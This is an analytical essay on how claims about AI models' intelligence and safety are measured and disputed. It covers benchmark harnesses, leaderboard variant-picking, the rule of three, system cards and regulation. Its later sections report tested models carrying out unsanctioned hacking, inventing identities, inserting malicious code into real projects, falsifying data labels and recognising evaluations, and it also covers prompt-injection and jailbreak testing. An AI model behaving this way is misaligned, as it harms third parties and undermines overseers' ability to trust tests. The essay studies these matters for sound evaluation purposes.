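| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

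TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. Opus 5 might have gained from better software too, since TNW mentions that a harness built by Nvidia took it from 30.2% to clearing every level. On the standard harness, Astra still scored about twice as high as Opus 5, but its lead was much smaller than OpenAI's table suggests. The table has no score for Fable 5.1, and the programmer Simon Willison noted at the launch that Fable 5 had no published result either, so OpenAI could not show that Astra beat Anthropic's best model on its most famous benchmark.

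ARC Prize considers the standard harness right for comparing models and the adapter right for measuring what a model can do with its maker's own features. Any developer can use those features, so 99.9% is a fair estimate of what a customer's system could score. A release criterion that compares two models should use the same harness for both or the best harness for each. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

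### Effort, limits, prompts and refusals

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computing a model spends on a problem, also changes scores. OpenAI's figures are "the maximum at any effort", according to its footnotes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores on the current version of the index at five settings, from 43 at low effort to 57 at max. The default, medium, scores 52, so someone who never changes the setting is using a model five points below the advertised one. That is a big difference on this index, where only six points separated the six leading models in September.

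A limit on time or steps can lower a model's score. On OpenAI's test of recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about seven to one. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With that score, the ratio is about 3.4 to one.

The instructions a model receives before the questions can also affect its score. For FrontierCode, a test of changes to open-source software, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI took these instructions from its coding product and did not tune them for the test, but it doesn't say whether the rival models received them too. Even with the instructions, Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of the test, slightly below Fable 5 and Opus 5.

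Some models lose points by refusing to answer. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. On a health test where Fable 5.1 declined some questions, OpenAI used Opus 5's answers instead. For a hacking test, it reported scores from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. These are reasonable ways to measure ability, but the resulting scores don't reflect the product that Anthropic's customers use. Performance and safety criteria can also conflict, since a developer could raise its performance scores by weakening its safeguards.

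Finally, test questions can leak into the training data, so OpenAI supplemented ExploitBench with a test of recent flaws. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and the lower score is better evidence that it can attack software it has never seen. The drop does not measure how much Astra had memorized, because the newer flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Sol also did far worse on them.

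### Why Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagreed

Outside organizations can remove some of these differences by running all the models themselves. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, gives every model the same prompts and grading rules. According to TNW, the company's launch-day tests placed Astra level with Sol, five points behind Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis then changed the index twice in six days.

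| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, at launch | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| 4.2, September 4 | Second | First | 4 points behind Astra |
| 4.3, by September 9 | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index while the models stayed the same. In version 4.2, it dropped GPQA because the best models were scoring close to the maximum, and added two tests of office work. In version 4.3, it adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, and replaced a test of banking support with one of business software. Astra had done worse than Sol on the banking test, but it led all other models on both tests introduced in version 4.3. It scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench to Fable 5.1's 52.0%, a lead worth 0.7 index points because the test makes up 10% of the index.

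Artificial Analysis revised its index the day after an odd result for a famous model, which looks suspicious. The company said it had worked on a new version for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during recent launches. It also argued that each change made sense in its own right. Fable 5.1 still led after the first revision, which counts against the idea that the company was trying to put Astra on top. Still, a developer whose criterion was "beats the best rival on the Intelligence Index" would have clearly failed it on September 3 and tied by September 9. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns against comparing scores from different versions for this reason.

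Epoch AI, a research organization, put Astra in first place. Epoch AI's *Models*, a ranked list, gives the OpenAI model of September 3 a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an Anthropic model of September 1, evidently Fable 5.1, a score of 164. The index builds on a method from school testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

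$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of results. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A two-point lead produces a different gap in scores on each benchmark. For models that solve around half the tasks, the gap is about 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI, an older puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, and about four on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. On a benchmark where both models score near the maximum, there is almost no gap. Epoch calculates a 90% interval for each model's capability, and without those intervals for the top two models, it is hard to say how secure Astra's first place was.

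Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagreed mostly because they measured different mixtures of abilities. Artificial Analysis chooses a small set of tests and sets their weights by hand. Epoch AI combines many more tests and uses a statistical fit to set their weights. It includes some scores reported by developers, which may be favorable, and offsets them with its own tests and independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch also uses each model's strongest result across settings, which would favor a model like Astra whose scores vary a lot with its setup.

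Results on a single test can also differ depending on who runs it. On DeepSWE, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol in its index of coding agents. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI reported that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, while Artificial Analysis found a lead of 7.1 points. The Artificial Analysis results were less favorable to OpenAI on DeepSWE but more favorable on Terminal-Bench, so the discrepancies don't look like simple exaggeration. Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, so a seven-point lead amounts to about five more tasks solved.

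Artificial Analysis found that Astra tied Fable 5.1 for first place on version 4.3 and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. The difference in cost might matter more than the tie. Astra had a strong case on that version under a non-inferiority standard, which requires only that a model be about as good as its rival, even though nobody could say it was the most intelligent model in the world.

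### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, then withdrew it and restored it later that afternoon. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed by the time it was restored. OpenAI told Fortune that it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the page but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

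Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's reported score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, and OpenAI has since restored the 87.8% figure on its page. Some changes helped Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, for example, each gained between one and two points on a health test. Sol's reported score on the test of recent flaws doubled to 11.5% before OpenAI restored the lower figure and added its note about the turn limit.

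An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimates. Noise is a plausible explanation for the FrontierMath change, since the published percentages fit a test of 41 problems and the drop of almost ten points would mean four fewer problems solved. The explanation is less reassuring for the hallucination test, where a change of 2.2 points halves the error rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in that test, which readers need to calculate how much of the change could be noise.

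Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or running a test again under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revisions, because the model version, settings and grading often change until the last days before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a figure. The archived copies don't show whether OpenAI was selecting good runs or correcting bad ones, since both would leave new numbers without an explanation. But some corrections were later reversed, which suggests haste more than a plan.

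### Which results companies choose to show

A company can mislead readers with accurate figures if it reports only the tests it did well on. OpenAI's table omits GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis ran its own adaptation of GDPval and found that Astra scored about 45 rating points lower than Sol. It also found that Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so the efficiency that OpenAI advertised may have reduced the quality of Astra's work. The table does include the Artificial Analysis index of coding agents but leaves Fable 5.1's score blank. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70 to Astra's 67.

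Both gaps may have innocent explanations. Fable 5.1 was only days old, and OpenAI did report its loss on the main index. But readers can't tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and chose to leave out the result.

Developers across the industry commonly choose which benchmarks to highlight. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), a paper at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. With so many to choose from, developers may highlight different benchmarks, and a reader comparing two models may find few in common.

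Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use the highlighted benchmarks less as standardized measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress, and that they put market position ahead of scientific comparison. They also observe that developers now establish which model is best mainly in company blog posts and press releases instead of peer-reviewed papers. Their data cover what companies chose to highlight, so they can't show how often a company ran a test and hid a poor result. Some of the variety in benchmarks is healthy, because old ones stop being useful when every good model scores near 100%.

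### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Public leaderboards should make selective reporting harder because someone other than the developer publishes the scores. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win about 64% of the time.

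Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released. Meta had mentioned this in its materials, but many readers missed it. When the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect and said it would revise its policies to prevent such confusion.

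Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Whatever Meta intended, a criterion based on the experimental version's score would have led to the approval of the wrong model, so the evidence has to come from the version the developer will publish.

Weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Llama 4. They examined about 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected data from the site to identify models that companies were testing under false names, ran simulations, and entered several private variants of their own to see how much doing so could help.

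"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants privately in a single month before the Llama 4 launch. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than a third. Companies can train on this data. In one experiment, raising its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how many places a model would climb on the live leaderboard.

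Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. They asked Arena to publish every private score, set a limit on private variants (such as three at a time), retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for comparison more fairly, and list all the models it had removed. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that Cohere's models appeared less often than others.

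LMArena rejected much of the criticism. Its co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". The organization argued that it is not unfair to one company if another submits more versions, and that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense when nobody else can test them. It was more receptive to the complaint about how often models appeared and indicated that it would change its sampling method. LMArena's point about unreleased models is reasonable for users choosing a chatbot, but anyone judging whether the winning score was partly luck needs to know how many versions the company tried, including those it never released.

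### How much luck adds to the best of 27

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score $T$ plus a random error with standard error $s$. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be

$$E[\text{highest score}] = T + c_N\, s, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

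where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the chance that a normal variable falls below $x$. The formula adds up each possible error, weighted by the chance that it is the largest of the $N$.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors |

The best of 27 equally good variants thus appears about two standard errors better than it is. This is just past the usual cut-off of 1.96 for claiming superiority. If a rival is exactly as good and its score rests on so many votes that we can ignore its error, a single variant will appear significantly better only 2.5% of the time. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is

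$$1 - 0.975^{27} \approx 0.50.$$

On Arena's scale, about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of 10 points. The winning variant's rating would be about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. If the site keeps collecting votes after the release and discards the old ones, the advantage disappears. If it adds the new votes to the old, the advantage shrinks slowly, to about two points after 10,800 more votes.

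In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by around 100 points. Luck alone could produce a gain that large only if each variant had about 30 votes, so a gain of this size requires variants that actually differ in how much voters like them. Part of the gain is then real, because the developer has found a version that people prefer. The higher score may still be a poor guide to coding ability or accuracy, as the Llama 4 case suggests. Nobody outside Meta knows how different its 27 variants were, so the two standard errors illustrate the effect of luck but do not estimate how much it raised Maverick's score.

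The same arithmetic applies when a company reports the best of several effort settings or runs. If it tested six equally good settings and reported only the highest score, that would raise the reported score by about 1.3 standard errors on average. Reporting the score from a fresh run at the chosen setting would remove this advantage.

### Making a claim checkable

A developer can prevent most of these disputes by specifying the measure, comparator and threshold before it sees any results, along with the benchmark's version, the harness and the effort setting. It would then report every run, including those of variants it decided not to publish. If it had to change something later, it could follow Chen's advice and explain the change next to the new figure.

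Hidden questions protect against leaks and deliberate training for the test. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2 and raised it to 45% in 4.3. But outsiders have to trust the evaluators who keep the questions hidden. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, treats Arena and the private leaderboards of companies such as Scale AI as evaluators that conceal some or all of their process. Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, which are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports on research into such errors and warns that developers may withhold good models because of untrustworthy scores. Evaluators could reduce this risk by letting independent experts audit hidden questions in confidence and by publishing questions after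 retiring them.

Tests run by outsiders help because the tester has less reason to favor one model, although testers still choose the settings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out its prompts, number of repeats, time limits and grading methods, so a developer that disputes a result can identify the choice it objects to. For tasks graded by AI, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the chance that a judge favors its own family. Outside testers should also use the version that customers will get, with its safeguards on, or state clearly that they did not.

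A claim of superiority also needs a margin of error for the lead. For example, OpenAI could have promised before the launch that Astra would beat Fable 5.1 by more than the margin of error when Artificial Analysis ran version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index with both models at their default settings. Astra would very probably have failed, since it trailed by 4.5 points even at its best setting.

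## How claims of safety are checked and disputed

OpenAI's launch slogan for GPT-6 Astra also called it the world's most "aligned" model. This is harder to check than the claim about intelligence because it is about what the model won't do. To support a claim that a model won't attack other people's computers, testers can only give it chances to attack and count how often it does.

### What zero failures can show

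After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with two services planted as a trap, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked either one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that this result is limited evidence about other situations, because the test used only two planted services and unusually difficult tasks.

Even on those tasks, a perfect record is compatible with occasional failures. If a model fails in a share $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

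$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and getting it down to one in a million takes 3 million.

A few hundred questions are usually enough to estimate a benchmark score to within several points, which is precise enough for many purposes. But a 1% rate of serious failures would be intolerable in a product people use millions of times a day.

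OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks is closer to the necessary scale. Across 54,218 tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 cases at severity level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged none at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of level-4 flags could still be as high as about one in 18,000. If users gave Astra a hypothetical one million similar tasks a day, there could be up to 55 level-4 flags daily.

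That limit applies only to failures the monitor can detect. If it detects a share $s$ of them, the limit on the true rate rises to about $3/(sn)$, so the limit doubles if the monitor misses half the failures. The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 dangerous requests by rewording 30 basic ones, and the model treats every version of a request alike. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

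The calculation works even less well for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to succeed and can try again. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page with instructions to steal data. OpenAI reported an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker could make more than 15 attempts or use attacks outside Gray Swan's collection.

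### System cards and tests without safeguards

The public learns about most of these tests from a system card, which the developer writes. Astra's card is long and fairly candid, and OpenAI has corrected it. On September 9, six days after releasing the model, OpenAI expanded the section on alignment to explain that a model can still fail in some settings even if no failures have been observed. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored. Two weeks later it revised some health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

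The card's safeguards section summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private partly because the details could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on that report when it approved the launch. Readers can therefore check whether the published results support the decision, but not whether the full argument does.

A developer needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without them show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the results can be very different from those for the finished product. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, well under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But Astra had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. If Astra had answered every question,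 its score would have been between the two. OpenAI used the higher figure because a person who got past the refusals might get correct answers.

For some dangers, OpenAI also trains a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra both with safeguards and in a helpful-only version. With safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%, which made it less useful to honest researchers.

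OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests gave the model without additional filters a safety score of 99.8%. This doesn't contradict SecureBio's result, because SecureBio used different requests and its own definition of a refusal. The difference shows how much a claim like "the model refuses dangerous requests" depends on who chose the requests. When it tested Sol, SecureBio had also noted that the answers a model gives when it fails to refuse vary in how dangerous they are, so even SecureBio's figure doesn't measure harm.

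A safeguard can work against one kind of failure and not another. OpenAI gives deployed agents a policy that tells them when to ask for a user's approval, and it tested Astra in simulated workplaces with and without the policy. The policy reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8% of cases to 4.3%, but improper data transfers stayed about the same, at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. The overall failure rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, which alone would not have shown readers that the policy gave no protection against improper data transfers.

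### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research and the security company Irregular tested Astra, and OpenAI included summaries of their findings in the system card. AISI is a government research body established in 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes work on more than 30 advanced systems over two years. Apollo looks for deception and sabotage, and Irregular tests models' ability to attack computer systems.

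| Tester | What it tested | What it found | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident | Malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly | Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated |
| Apollo Research | Honesty in a simulated research task | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing |
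| SecureBio | Virology knowledge | 57.8%, the highest score it had seen on this test | The score leaves out questions that Astra refused |
| Irregular | Attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only seven challenges at the hardest level |

AISI's result is the most awkward for OpenAI. Astra did well on most of the company's own tests of whether it respects limits. For example, when another model blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. AISI changed the situation and found violations in 12% of runs. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into projects unrelated to its task. The runs were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

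On September 28, AISI published a fuller report. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes the report's finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's statement that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope was true of OpenAI's own tests, but AISI's test suggests the opposite. A more explicit instruction cut the rate thirtyfold, which is useful for customers to know, but many of them will give instructions as vague as those in the first version of AISI's test.

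Outsiders can also miss what the developer finds. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and left it to work, and after 29 hours it had broken into a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to do the same to the official version. Had OpenAI relied on Irregular alone, it might have placed Astra below the Critical level. Irregular's zero out of seven on the hardest challenges is weak evidence in any case. The exact formula allows a true success rate of about 35%. (The shortcut $3/n$ is inaccurate for so few trials.)

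Four private companies that specialize in getting past safeguards reported no jailbreaks (tricks for defeating a model's refusals) that were serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. These testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the four companies could see only which of their requests each safeguard had blocked. A report that outside experts found no serious jailbreaks is much weaker evidence of safety if readers don't know how much the experts could see.

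The number of runs also affects what a test finds. Apollo ran the task thousands of times with Astra, which falsified labels in 0.17% of runs. If Apollo had run it only 100 times, as it did with Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned, because it had little time and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

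### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026).

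The 96% figure means that testers had very few runs in which Mythos 5.2 apparently never considered whether it was being tested, so they can't simply assume that its good behavior in the test will carry over to ordinary use. The figure does not mean that the model behaves well only under observation. Considering whether something is a test is different from concluding that it is, and a model that concludes it is being tested may still act as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from a single test.

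In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it has considered that it might be under evaluation. Of 300 clean runs, only the 12 in which it did not consider this would then provide any evidence about its behavior elsewhere. By the same formula as before, its failure rate in real use could be as high as 22%, instead of 1%. No one has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the 96% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

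Testers therefore need to measure whether awareness changes what a model does. Anthropic comes closer to this by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness to a specific choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how large the effect on behavior was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The criticism is fair, because such a choice could be as harmless as remarking that the scenario looks artificial.

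OpenAI checked whether awareness of being evaluated could explain why Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol in its simulation of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. OpenAI then removed every task on which either model had shown signs of awareness. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Awareness expressed in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, but the comparison can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

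Researchers can also disagree about the cause of the same improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they realized they were being tested.

A model can be wrong about whether its targets are real, as Mythos 5 showed in July 2026. During an AISI hacking evaluation, it tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided without good reason that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that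 attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the scenario isn't real. Good behavior should be discounted more, because a model that suspects a test may have a motive to behave well. AISI's Robert Kirk applied the same reasoning to Astra. According to Jackson, he wrote that its behavior was still concerning because it attacked targets "it stated were real".

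### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about the risks or their compliance.

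*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Once a model reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and had explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model.

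The two sides also disagreed about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was not, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked the ability.

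OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if they were, OpenAI was asking for a lot of trust by settling the ambiguity in its own favor in the same document that announced the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so OpenAI could have clarified the rule with little effort before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

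The complaint did not lead to a public ruling at the time. The office of California's attorney general told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Under this law, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, so a watchdog group can publicize a suspected breach but cannot sue the developer over it.

The law may also cover fewer models than it seems to. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models reportedly fall below its computing threshold for a frontier model. If the state's method of counting gives the same result, the law's duties for frontier models would not apply to them.

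### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a voluntary promise

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a promise that was not legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess their models' risks, report publicly on what the models can do, and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the assessments.

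Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, the model still had no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. But the public could already use the model, and calling a release experimental does not reduce the harm a person can do by misusing it.

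In an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on August 29 of breaking its commitments. TIME reported that the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and that the letter said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the letter. In a statement on the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), Browne warned of a race to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards if companies treat such commitments as optional.

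Google replied that it was honoring the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. It also confirmed that AISI did not have access before the release. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model afterwards. Google could add that the commitment to report publicly sets no deadline, so publishing a model card three weeks late does not violate its wording.

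That defense is more convincing for the late card than for Google's failure to disclose who had tested the model. When outsiders learn the test results only after a release, they can't use them to argue against the release, and early users accept a risk they know nothing about. The parliamentarians could not compel Google to act. They got a public explanation, and the list of parliamentarians on PauseAI's page has since grown to 63, but Google faced no penalty because the commitments do not provide for one.

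### Who should decide

The developer usually makes the final decision itself, as OpenAI did both when it released GPT-6 Astra and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson thinks the cancellation was probably right but that OpenAI should not have made the decision. A developer gains financially from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also failed several times to contain its models internally. According to the article, it waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Competitors that are behind have even stronger reasons to release quickly. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to publish.

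This argument is strong because it applies even if OpenAI is careful. A company that cancels one model at a cost to itself has given some evidence of good faith, but nobody else can make it cancel another. But the developer knows the most about its model. Apollo had three days with Astra, and AISI's evaluations did not cover many kinds of bad behavior. A government that took over the decision with no better access would often have to rely on the developer's tests.

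AISI has the expertise to advise on decisions about publishing AI models but no power to make them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop standards with AI companies.

In a June 2026 executive order, the US government called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not intend to require licenses. Yet on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026),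 an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the government's actions work like a licensing system.

These actions show that a government can stop a release quickly, and they answer Jackson's objection that only companies decide. But without a published threshold, a developer can't look up the standard its model will have to meet. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), in The Information, suggests that this won't change soon. If the government does not say what evidence led it to block or allow a model, outsiders are even less able to check its decision than OpenAI's.

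The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from theft. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice described earlier. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

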